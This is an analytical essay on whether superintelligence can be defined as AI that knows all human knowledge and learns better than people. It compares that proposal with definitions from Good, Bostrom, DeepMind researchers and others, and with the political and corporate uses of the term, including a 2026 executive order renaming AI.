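# Can superintelligence be defined as AI that knows all human knowledge and learns better than people?

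## The proposed definition and how a definition can be tested

Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all intellectual domains. Most writers treat it as hypothetical. A 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term, and AI companies have since named laboratories after it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for AI that matches human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who heads Microsoft's AI division, describes AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it. The essay *Keep the Future Human* reserves "full" AGI for systems that work at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks and can also acquire new skills. No single human meets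 that standard, and the essay places superintelligence above it.

Suleyman's is a performance definition, based on how well a system does tasks, regardless of what it knows or how it became able to do them. The proposed definition, which also appears in public debate, is roughly that superintelligence is AI that knows all human knowledge (the knowledge condition) and surpasses people in learning (the learning condition). It doesn't mention doing anything well except learning.

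The wording has no known author. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, came fairly close in a speech of September 2025, available in English in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Wu described three stages. AI models first learn from humans, which is possible because the internet has turned nearly all of humanity's knowledge into digital text. They then assist humans by using tools. Finally, they surpass humans because they draw raw data directly from the physical world and teach themselves, with every interaction adjusting the model a little. Both halves of the proposed definition appear in these stages, but Wu defines superintelligence itself as an intelligence that surpasses human cognition and can improve itself. The writer Afra's translation gives the same meaning. The stages describe one way AI might reach superintelligence, and there could be others.

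Suleyman also included learning in the definition he gave in an interview with Bloomberg (2025). He said the industry now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that can learn any new task and that outperforms all of humanity combined at everything. This definition doesn't mention knowledge and relies mostly on performance.

### What the words leave open

The word "people" in the proposed definition is ambiguous. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* offers several comparison classes (the humans a system has to beat). A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, refers to outperforming "all humans", which could mean each human individually or everyone combined. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, imagines AI smarter than all eight billion people together. The mathematician I. J. Good, writing in the 1960s,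 used the best individual as the bar: "any man, however clever".

What counts as superintelligence depends on whether it is compared with one person or with humanity as a whole. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies and religions, which can do what no human can do alone. Weyl has a point if the comparison is with one person, since no individual could build an airliner. But the claim fails if the comparison is with all of humanity, because corporations are part of humanity.

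The proposed definition seems to compare AI with humanity on knowledge but with a single person on learning. Any one person has only a small part of "all human knowledge", which humanity holds collectively, while "surpasses people in learning" most naturally means that the system learns better than a person does. Using humanity as the standard for both conditions would make the learning condition far harder to meet, because humanity learns through universities, laboratories and centuries of trial and error, while using a single person for both would make the knowledge condition almost trivial.

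The word "knows" is also unclear. A hard disk with a million books on it contains a lot of human knowledge, but few people would say that the disk knows anything. According to Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the popular idea of intelligence a century ago probably included memorisation and fast calculation. Computers then became vastly better than people at both, and people stopped counting these abilities as intelligence because they were so narrow. So knowing presumably requires more than storage. The system might have to recall a fact when asked, explain it, or apply it to a problem without being told that it is relevant. The definition also leaves open whether a system knows what it can look up in two seconds. And people have never written down much of what they know, such as how to calm a frightened horse.

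The proposed definition does not specify which measure of learning "surpass" refers to. Suppose one learner can play a decent game of chess after twenty games but never gets much better, while another needs a million games but ends up beating the world champion. The first has better sample efficiency, meaning that it needs less data or practice to reach a given level of skill, but the second reaches a higher level. Learners can also be compared by how many different things they can learn, how long their skills last, or how much they forget when they move on to something new. The definition also sets no margin, so even a tiny advantage would be enough.

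### Reporting, stipulating and testing

Whether such vagueness is a fault depends on what the definition is for. Dictionary makers report how people use a word, and their entries can be right or wrong about that use. If the proposed definition is meant as this kind of report, it would be right if it matched how researchers, companies and politicians use the word "superintelligence".

A writer can also stipulate a meaning by announcing what a term will mean. Hector Zenil of King's College London did this in an interview in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). His team assumes that a superintelligence is a system "flawless at abstracting key features of data" and at predicting whatever is predictable. A stipulated meaning can be a poor fit even though it cannot be false, and Zenil's is demanding. By his own account it rules out humans, and it would also rule out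 a machine that beat every expert in every field but occasionally made a mistake.

Zenil's team then turned the definition into an operational test, a procedure whose result settles whether the word applies. They gave leading chatbots tasks in abstraction, in inverse problems (working back from a result to the process that produced it) and in predicting and generating short sequences. Some newer models did worse than older ones. These results show how the models handle sequences and abstraction, but they count as evidence about superintelligence only if one accepts the stipulated definition.

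The most useful way to read the proposed definition is probably as what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces a loose everyday concept with a sharper one that does better work in science. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's method to intelligence. On this view it makes little sense to ask whether a definition is correct. One asks whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, by four criteria:

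- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, the new one can take its place. Chen's example of a failure is a definition of intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is beautifully exact and has nothing to do with the subject.
- Exactness: the wording has one meaning and connects to other well-defined concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the concept supports general laws, predictions and measurements.
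- Simplicity.

A definition can depart from a word's everyday meaning if the new concept is more fruitful. The word "fish" once covered whales and seals, but zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept let them say more that was true of every fish.

By these criteria, the proposed definition is simple but inexact. Chen's example of inexact wording is a dictionary entry that defines intelligence partly as the ability to "learn well", which can mean different things for a human and an AI system. Carnap concluded that people who argued over the meaning of "probability" were confusing two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. The proposed definition may have the same problem because it combines knowledge and learning.

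### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A grandmother is a woman who has a grandchild. Both conditions are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone, since many women have no grandchildren and grandfathers have them too. Together they are sufficient, which makes the definition a good one. Even if every grandmother in a village wore glasses, glasses would not be part of what a grandmother is, because we can imagine a grandmother without them. Thought experiments about superintelligence can be used to test definitions in the same way, and they are hard to avoid as long as nobody can point to an undisputed example.

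Write S for "is superintelligent", K for the knowledge condition and L for the learning condition. The proposed definition then claims

S ⇔ (K ∧ L)

which means that a system is superintelligent exactly when it meets both conditions. Two kinds of counterexample would sink it. One is a superintelligent system that fails a condition, say because it has never taken in the parish records of Shropshire. The other is a system that meets both conditions and still falls short of superintelligence.

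The formula does not require either condition to be sufficient alone. If L alone guaranteed S, every superhuman learner would already know all human knowledge, because S guarantees K under the formula. The first half of the definition would then add nothing. Likewise, if K alone guaranteed S, the second half would add nothing.

We can test each condition by asking whether it is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and whether anyone can measure it. Measurability is not a logical requirement, but a definition that nobody can apply is of little use to a regulator or an engineer. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that superintelligence has no universally agreed technical threshold.

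Researchers mostly measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that allows different systems to be compared. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, consists of very hard academic questions and mainly tests knowledge. ARC-AGI mainly tests learning, using puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out from a few examples or by exploring. The choice of benchmark can determine how a system is rated. *What is AI superintelligence?*, from the ADM+S Centre in Australia, gives the example of DALL-E, a program that makes images from descriptions. DALL-E could rank near the top of a rating scale because 99% of humans could not draw what it draws, or near the bottom because it makes errors that no human would make. The word "all" in the knowledge condition adds another difficulty. A benchmark covers only a sample of human knowledge, so even a perfect score cannot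 show that a system knows everything, though a single wrong answer can show that it does not.

### The same split in psychology

Psychologists have made a similar distinction in human intelligence since the 1940s, when Raymond Cattell separated crystallised from fluid intelligence. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, which testers measure with vocabulary and general-knowledge questions. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In a typical test item, people see a grid of abstract figures with one missing and choose the figure that completes the pattern. Fluid scores tend to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary stays steady or grows until late in life, which suggests that the tests measure two different things.

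Cattell also thought that people develop crystallised intelligence by using their fluid ability to learn. This would help to explain why the two correlate in humans, and why an examiner can infer something about a child's fluid ability from the size of the child's vocabulary. The same inference doesn't hold for machines, because a program's enormous vocabulary can result from the enormous amount of computing power its makers used to train it.

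The psychology matches the proposed definition only loosely. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle once is different from remembering the method and using it a year later, and the learning condition presumably requires both. Still, the psychology gives a reason to examine the knowledge and learning conditions separately before combining them.

### How a language model stores and takes in information

Today's best-known AI systems are built on language models, programs that predict text. Developers collect a large part of the public internet along with books and computer code, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train the model to predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. A model continues "the capital of Peru is" with "Lima"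 because many of these small adjustments have made "Lima" the likely continuation. Nobody typed in that fact, and the model has no entry for Peru that someone could open as in a database. In further training, the model learns from human examples and ratings, or by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

In most products, training then stops, leaving a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change while people use it. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, told a conference in Shanghai that most machine learning today serves to transfer existing human knowledge to "static, non-learning AI", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Sutton is describing AI built to meet the proposed definition's knowledge condition but not its learning condition.

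A frozen model can still take in new information through its context window, which is the text it can process at one time. This includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that a person or program has added. A model given the rules of a card game invented that morning may play it passably. In a new conversation without the rules, it can no longer play the game, because its parameters did not change. Developers partly work around this with software that saves notes and inserts them into later context windows.

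"Know" and "learn" therefore each have two meanings for a language model. A fact can be in the model's parameters or in its context window. The model can learn through training, which takes far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and makes lasting changes, or by picking up a pattern from a few examples in the window, which is quick but makes no lasting changes. Human learning does not divide in this way, so anyone who claims that a model learns better or worse than people has to specify which process they mean. Chen makes a similar complaint about the word "memory", noting that one can buy more of it for a computer.

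People close to the industry disagree about whether current AI falls short of the definition in knowledge or in learning. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in a post that the remaining gaps before models greatly surpass humanity in every field "are no longer intelligence", but know-how in particular domains, "plumbing" and experimentation (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). The same month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, repeated his long-standing argument that current models lack basic learning capabilities, which holds back their productivity at work. Both may be describing the same defect, since a model that learned on the job as a new employee does would pick up much of the know-how that Wang finds missing.

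## How Good, Bostrom and later researchers define superintelligence

Wang and Patel disagree about what current models are missing. The definitions of superintelligence that researchers cite most often don't address that question, because they describe how well a system must perform without listing the components it needs. The oldest of these definitions is from 1965.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

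In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine has to beat the best chess player at chess, the best translator at translation, and so on for every intellectual activity. But the definition compares it only with individuals, so it doesn't have to outdo an organization such as a university.

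Good reasoned from his definition that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any human and could design even better machines. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The argument has a gap, because each further improvement could take more effort than the last, even for a machine that designs better than any human. The definition is still fruitful in Carnap's sense, since it leads to a prediction in two steps.

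### Bostrom's wordings of 1998 and 2014

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields. He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. His *FAQ*, posted online in August 1998, used nearly the same wording but replaced "much smarter than" with "greatly outperforms". That version is easier to apply because one can compare performance on a task without first defining smartness.

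In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chapter later, he describes superintelligence as outperforming the best current human minds across "many very general cognitive domains", and admits that this is still quite vague. The chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify because it is smart only at chess. For systems that excel in one domain, he suggests naming the domain. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best human engineers but might not be good at anything else.

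Bostrom's 2014 wording omits general wisdom, and an example in the book suggests why. He imagines an organisation whose huge, well-coordinated staff can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. It neglects a danger to its survival and collapses. He would still call it superintelligent if its abilities were great enough, and he warns against including every admirable trait in the concept of intelligence.

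Bostrom also changed his view of organisations. In 1998 he wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In his 2014 book he allowed that a group could qualify, but only if it were far more capable than any that exists. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* follows the book and calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. The 2014 view is a better answer to Weyl's claim about corporations than the 1998 one, because it does not depend on what an "intellect" is.

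Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He thinks several routes might lead to superintelligence, including whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. A definition that named one technology would exclude other systems with the same abilities.

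Bostrom also leaves open whether a superintelligence has conscious experiences. His book is mainly about how superintelligence could arise and what would happen afterwards, and a system could be able to design a new weapon whether or not it was conscious. He grants that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, presumably including how people ought to treat the system.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

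Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on his book, illustrates ways of being better with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, make more cakes or make better ones.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulated brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, doubted in a lecture at Gresham College that speed itself makes a program more intelligent, since engineers can always get more speed by running enough processors in parallel. His objection holds if intelligence means the range of problems a system can solve at all. But most people would say that someone who finishes in an afternoon what takes others four years outperforms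 them.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the talent of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* objected that more people don't automatically produce more genius, since Europe had Newton in 1700 with fewer than 200 million people. By the commenter's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. The commenter's explanation was that the scientific community can't absorb most of what its members produce, while another commenter thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Because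 the figures fit both explanations, they don't show that MegaEarth would fall short of superintelligence, only that a large population doesn't guarantee it.

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. No known example exists, so he explains the idea by comparison. The brains of elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than ours, yet these animals have no complex language and make few long-term plans. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, although their minds otherwise work normally. All humans may likewise lack talents that some other mind could have. A system with a new talent as useful as language would be a quality superintelligence. Adding more ordinary minds might not make up for the missing talent. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers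 could produce a masterpiece equal to *In Search of Lost Time*.

Quality seems to be more than speed. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out by hand any computation that a machine performs, but they wouldn't need to understand any of it, and the work could take longer than the age of the universe.

Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, but they fit the proposed definition to different degrees. An emulated brain starts out knowing what one person knew. At five seconds a book, it could read about six million books in a year, which is still far from everything people have written. It also needs as many examples as that person did to learn something new, though it gets through them faster. So if Bostrom is right to call it a superintelligence, a system can be superintelligent before it knows all human knowledge and without needing fewer examples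 than a human to learn.

### Arbital, *Levels of AGI* and *From AGI to ASI*

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, rates a machine separately in each domain. The scale has five grades:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
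- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: impossible to improve on.

A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. "At least optimal" covers games such as tic-tac-toe, in which two careful players always draw. No machine can far surpass a careful human at such games, so Good's definition, taken literally, would make an ultraintelligent machine impossible.

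Arbital adds that a superintelligence would presumably not know everything. For example, it might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But it would be "epistemically efficient" relative to humans, meaning that no person or group could tell in advance which way its estimates were wrong. If someone reasoned that its answer was probably 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, the system would already have accounted for their lightness.

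The same idea applies to plans. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence which wants as much as possible of some quantity U will follow plan π₀, and a human can think of a plan π₁ such that

E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the amount of U to expect from plan π. Then the prediction is probably wrong, because the system would have thought of π₁ too, or of something better.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2024), grade AI systems by performance and generality. "Competent" means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" means reaching the 90th percentile, and "virtuoso" the 99th. Level 5, "superhuman", means outperforming all humans. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, and only a general system at level 5 counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI). A system only slightly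 better than the best human at everything would qualify, so in that respect the standard is lower than Good's or Bostrom's.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues set a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since revised. They define ASI as AI that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose this bar partly to avoid deciding whether a system made up of millions of copies of one model is an individual or a group.

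As a rough benchmark, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a large corporation or a whole specialised research field, working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, it would have to outdo 300,000 person-years of work in one year.

The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a cut-off, people could match any ASI by building one and using it. But a system built in 2026 would know sixteen years of science that the experts do not, so part of its lead on a protein design problem, for example, could come from better information. Bostrom similarly fixed his human baseline at 2014, but his baseline human has access to the information sources of a developed country, so the machine gets less credit for facts that anyone could look up.

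Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that does no better with human help than without it. They decided against this because it would raise the bar further and because people might take it to mean that humans would be obsolete. A system that works at expert level in every field, but no higher, falls between their definitions of AGI and ASI. They say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, while the essay *Keep the Future Human* calls nearly the same thing full AGI.

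| Definition | Range of domains | Comparison class | Margin | Knowledge or learning mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any individual, however clever | "Far surpass" | Neither |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Neither |
| Bostrom, 2014 book | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans; later, the best current human minds | "Greatly exceeds" | Neither |
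| Arbital | Every cognitive domain | All humans | Significant, or else optimal performance | Neither, though its estimates must be at least as good as any human's |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | All humans, individually | None | Learning new skills, as one ability among others |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Large groups of experts | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Neither |

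### Where knowledge and learning come in

Morris and colleagues treat learning as part of generality. They count learning new skills and knowing when to ask a human for help as metacognitive abilities, which concern how a system manages its own thinking. A system that could never learn a new skill would be limited to the tasks it could already do, which is a good reason not to call it general. But learning is only one requirement, so a brilliant learner that hadn't yet learned to translate, prove theorems or plan a project would not be at level 5.

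Good and Bostrom discuss learning at length, but as a way to build the machine rather than as part of the definition. Good expected an artificial neural network that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, from an instructor who taught it much like a child. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes the capacity to learn as an integral part of any design for general intelligence.

In 1998, however, Bostrom pointed out two ways for machines to improve without learning. Moving a human-level AI to faster hardware would make it smarter, at least in the sense of speed. And once one AI excelled in some field, engineers could copy its program or the strengths of its connections into other AIs, which would then perform equally well without training. A definition that required superhuman learning might exclude such copies even if they outperformed every human expert.

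Good considered knowledge less important. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a computer of the 1960s could already store that many. He admired human memory for its recall rather than its capacity, and believed that the greatest mental achievements take more than memory. A chess program could sometimes beat a grandmaster using only a stored opening trap, which he called a "hollow victory". To make memorised openings useless, he suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions.

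Wilks suggested that a system might be superintelligent because it had a very large memory and an efficient, reliable way of finding things in it. This is the closest that any of these writers comes to the knowledge condition, though the system would still have to use what it found. Genewein and colleagues treat memory as one of several advantages that digital systems have over people. They note that current models can already memorise large parts of the internet, but say these models are not yet general enough for AGI.

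### The case for performance definitions

The main argument for defining superintelligence by performance is that most of the consequences people care about depend on what a system can do. For example, a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether an AI can break into a power grid. How the AI acquired that ability may matter to engineers who want to remove it, but the danger is the same regardless of how much the AI has read about power grids.

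Performance is also easier to observe than knowledge. Researchers can give a machine and a group of experts the same task and compare the results, but they have no way to list everything a language model knows. Morris and colleagues similarly recommend defining AGI by capabilities rather than processes. They don't require a system to think like a human or be conscious, and they note that researchers currently have no accepted way to measure consciousness.

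Because Bostrom's definition doesn't mention knowledge or learning, it also lets researchers investigate whether great knowledge and fast learning always lead to great performance, and whether anything else does. The proposed definition assumes that they always do and that nothing else does. If this were true, the two definitions would pick out the same systems.

A weakness of performance definitions is that a high score on today's tasks isn't enough to predict how a system will do on a task nobody has tried yet. Good's chess program with its stored trap is an example of how a win can mislead. Knowing that a system was an excellent learner would give a better reason to expect it to cope with new tasks. Defenders of performance definitions can reply that the test should include unfamiliar tasks, such as Good's shuffled chess pieces. This would cover part of the learning condition without making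 learning the whole definition.

### How many domains are "virtually all"?

The phrase "virtually all domains" is vague because there is no agreed list of domains. Suppose a list has 100 domains and a machine is superhuman in 95 of them, which sounds like virtually all. Someone then splits each of the other five into twenty smaller domains, so that music becomes harmony, orchestration, sight-reading and so on. The same machine is now superhuman in 95 of 195 domains, which is less than half.

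Genewein and colleagues reply that they don't need a sharp threshold. They see intelligence as a continuum and only need a large gap between AGI and ASI to discuss how one might lead to the other. People can likewise discuss tall buildings without agreeing on a minimum height. A loose definition works for forecasting, but a law against building superintelligence would need a more precise threshold.

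Counting domains also ignores how much each one matters. Most people would still call a machine superintelligent if it fell short of humans only at judging wine, but they might hesitate if it fell short only at long-term planning. Arbital avoids this problem by dropping "virtually" and requiring the machine to excel in every cognitive domain. That seems too strict, because a single odd weakness would disqualify the machine.

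### Is "smarter" a single scale?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. In Kelly's view, minds have many kinds of ability in different amounts, so humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale.

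Kelly is probably right that there are many dimensions, but most performance definitions can do without a single scale. For each domain d, let a be the machine's performance, h the best human's performance and m the required margin. Leaving aside domains like tic-tac-toe, the machine is a superintelligence if

a(d) ≥ h(d) + m(d) for every domain d.

This approach compares machines with people separately in each domain, such as chess or translation, so no one has to decide how much chess matters relative to translation. If a machine is far ahead in every domain, it is ahead overall no matter how the domains are weighted.

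The objection is stronger for machines with jagged abilities, which are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Whether such a machine is smarter than a person overall depends on how much each task counts. Universal intelligence, the formal measure that Genewein and colleagues use as a loose guide, gives simpler tasks more weight, but other weights would give other rankings. So for now "smarter than humans" is often unclear, even if it would be clear for a machine that far surpassed people at everything.

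Kelly also argued that no such machine is likely, because engineers face trade-offs and specialised minds will always outperform a general-purpose one. These trade-offs are real when resources are fixed, but a data centre has far more computing power and electricity than a brain, so a machine could be less efficient than a human specialist and still outperform one. It could also contain specialised parts, or use separate programs to play chess and predict protein shapes, as people do.

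Kelly's objection also applies to the learning part of the proposed definition, because learning has several dimensions, such as sample efficiency and final skill level. Unless someone decides how much each dimension counts, a machine clearly learns better than people only if it is ahead in all of them.

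## How politicians, companies and campaigners use the word

Campaigners, executives and politicians seldom explain which dimensions of intelligence they mean by superintelligence. Most define it by how well an AI performs, but they differ on whom it must outperform and by how much. The US government now also uses the word without any standard of ability.

### What campaigners want to prohibit

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people have signed, including Prince Harry and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

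The statement doesn't define superintelligence. A context note above it describes superintelligence as something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and says many leading AI companies aim to build it. This description is close to Bostrom's definition and doesn't mention knowledge or learning. The note contrasts superintelligence with AI tools, which it says may bring health and prosperity. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, draws the same contrast. Someone could therefore sign the statement and still want better AI tools, such as software for detecting cancer.

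In March 2026, a draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) for a moratorium on new data centres quoted the statement's call for a prohibition but omitted the note that defines superintelligence. The lack of a definition may not matter much for a petition. Two signatories can agree that nobody should build superintelligence even if one imagines a machine slightly better than the best individual and the other imagines one that outthinks all of humanity combined. They would disagree only once a company was about to build the weaker machine.

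### Humanity combined, "every way" and ten thousand times

Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, and Suleyman both compare AI with all of humanity combined, which is a much higher standard than outperforming each individual. A machine could be a better mathematician than anyone alive and still prove fewer theorems in a year than all the world's mathematicians together.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told investors in July 2025 that his company defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. This is stricter than the petition's "essentially all", which allows a few exceptions. A machine that beat people at everything except telling jokes would not meet Zuckerberg's definition. But he doesn't say by how much the machine has to surpass human intelligence, or whose intelligence he means.

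Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that artificial superintelligence would be ten thousand times smarter than people. A multiple like this only makes sense on a scale with a unit and a true zero. One rock can be ten thousand times as heavy as another because zero kilograms means no mass. IQ has no true zero. Psychologists set the average score at 100 and usually count 15 points as one standard deviation, so an IQ of 200 would be extraordinarily rare but would not mean twice the intelligence of an average person.

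One could give Son's number a meaning by choosing something countable for it to measure, such as speed. Bostrom's emulated brain, running at ten thousand times human speed, would then qualify even if it had only an ordinary person's talents. The number could also measure output, in which case the machine would do as much research as ten thousand scientists. Son's number fits both machines, though they could be very different.

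### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing regulations and contracts can keep the old wording. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which includes the full text, says the change is meant to improve the technology's image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

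The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can pursue goals set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. A program that predicts whether an email is spam fits this description, and so does Deep Fritz, the chess program that Bostrom excluded from superintelligence. The definition does not require a system to outperform any group by any margin. It comes from an act that took effect on 1 January 2021 (CounselStack), nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

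The order's stipulated definition is a poor explication by Carnap's criteria. It fails on similarity because it covers countless programs that nobody would have called superintelligent, and on fruitfulness because the new term picks out exactly the same systems as the old one. Some people, including the economist Noah Smith, think current systems are superintelligent, but the order would cover the spam filter even if Smith were wrong.

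The renaming also leaves officials who follow the order without an obvious term for the kind of machine the petition is about. Read literally, "a ban on super intelligence" in a federal report would include spam filters.

In its opening section, the order justifies the new name by what AI can do. According to the order, frontier systems, the most capable ones available, do much more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and they let Americans achieve what was previously impossible in science, medicine and almost every other field. This suggests a different measure, based on what people can achieve with a machine's help. But a microscope also lets people do what was previously impossible, so a definition based on that measure would need something more.

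### The missing federal definition

The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The definition has to reflect the capabilities described in the opening section. Kratsios also has to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI, and propose any changes needed in other statutes.

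Yeni Safak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the White House wants a definition that reflects the "continuously advancing technological frontier". That could make the law hard to apply, because if only systems at the frontier count, a system could be a super intelligence in 2026 and stop being one by 2028 without having changed. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing a date for the comparison, as Genewein and colleagues did when they gave their imagined experts the technology of 2010.

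No proposed text appears to have become public by the start of December 2026. Kratsios only had to send it to the president, and *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order doesn't specify whether anyone else will see it. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so any proposal will need their support from January. Changing the definition could affect which products existing AI laws cover.

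The new name has spread through the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, has said it is updating its communications. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. Arnold & Porter note that it recommends internal controls and outside audits for every company that trains and deploys "frontier models". The accord therefore doesn't need a threshold for superintelligence, although it would need one for "frontier".

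Trump has also tried to change how people outside the government speak. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, the day of Kratsios's deadline, he complained about a Fox News presenter who kept saying "artificial" instead of the new term. He wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates securities markets. IBTimes UK's *'It's Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the SEC had announced no formal requirement for media organisations.

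The SEC has some influence over how listed companies describe their business. According to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), it could issue guidance or have its staff question companies whose filings use the old term. One of its statutes also lets it define terms and tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and an analysis of its costs and benefits. Companies could challenge the rule on First Amendment free-speech grounds.

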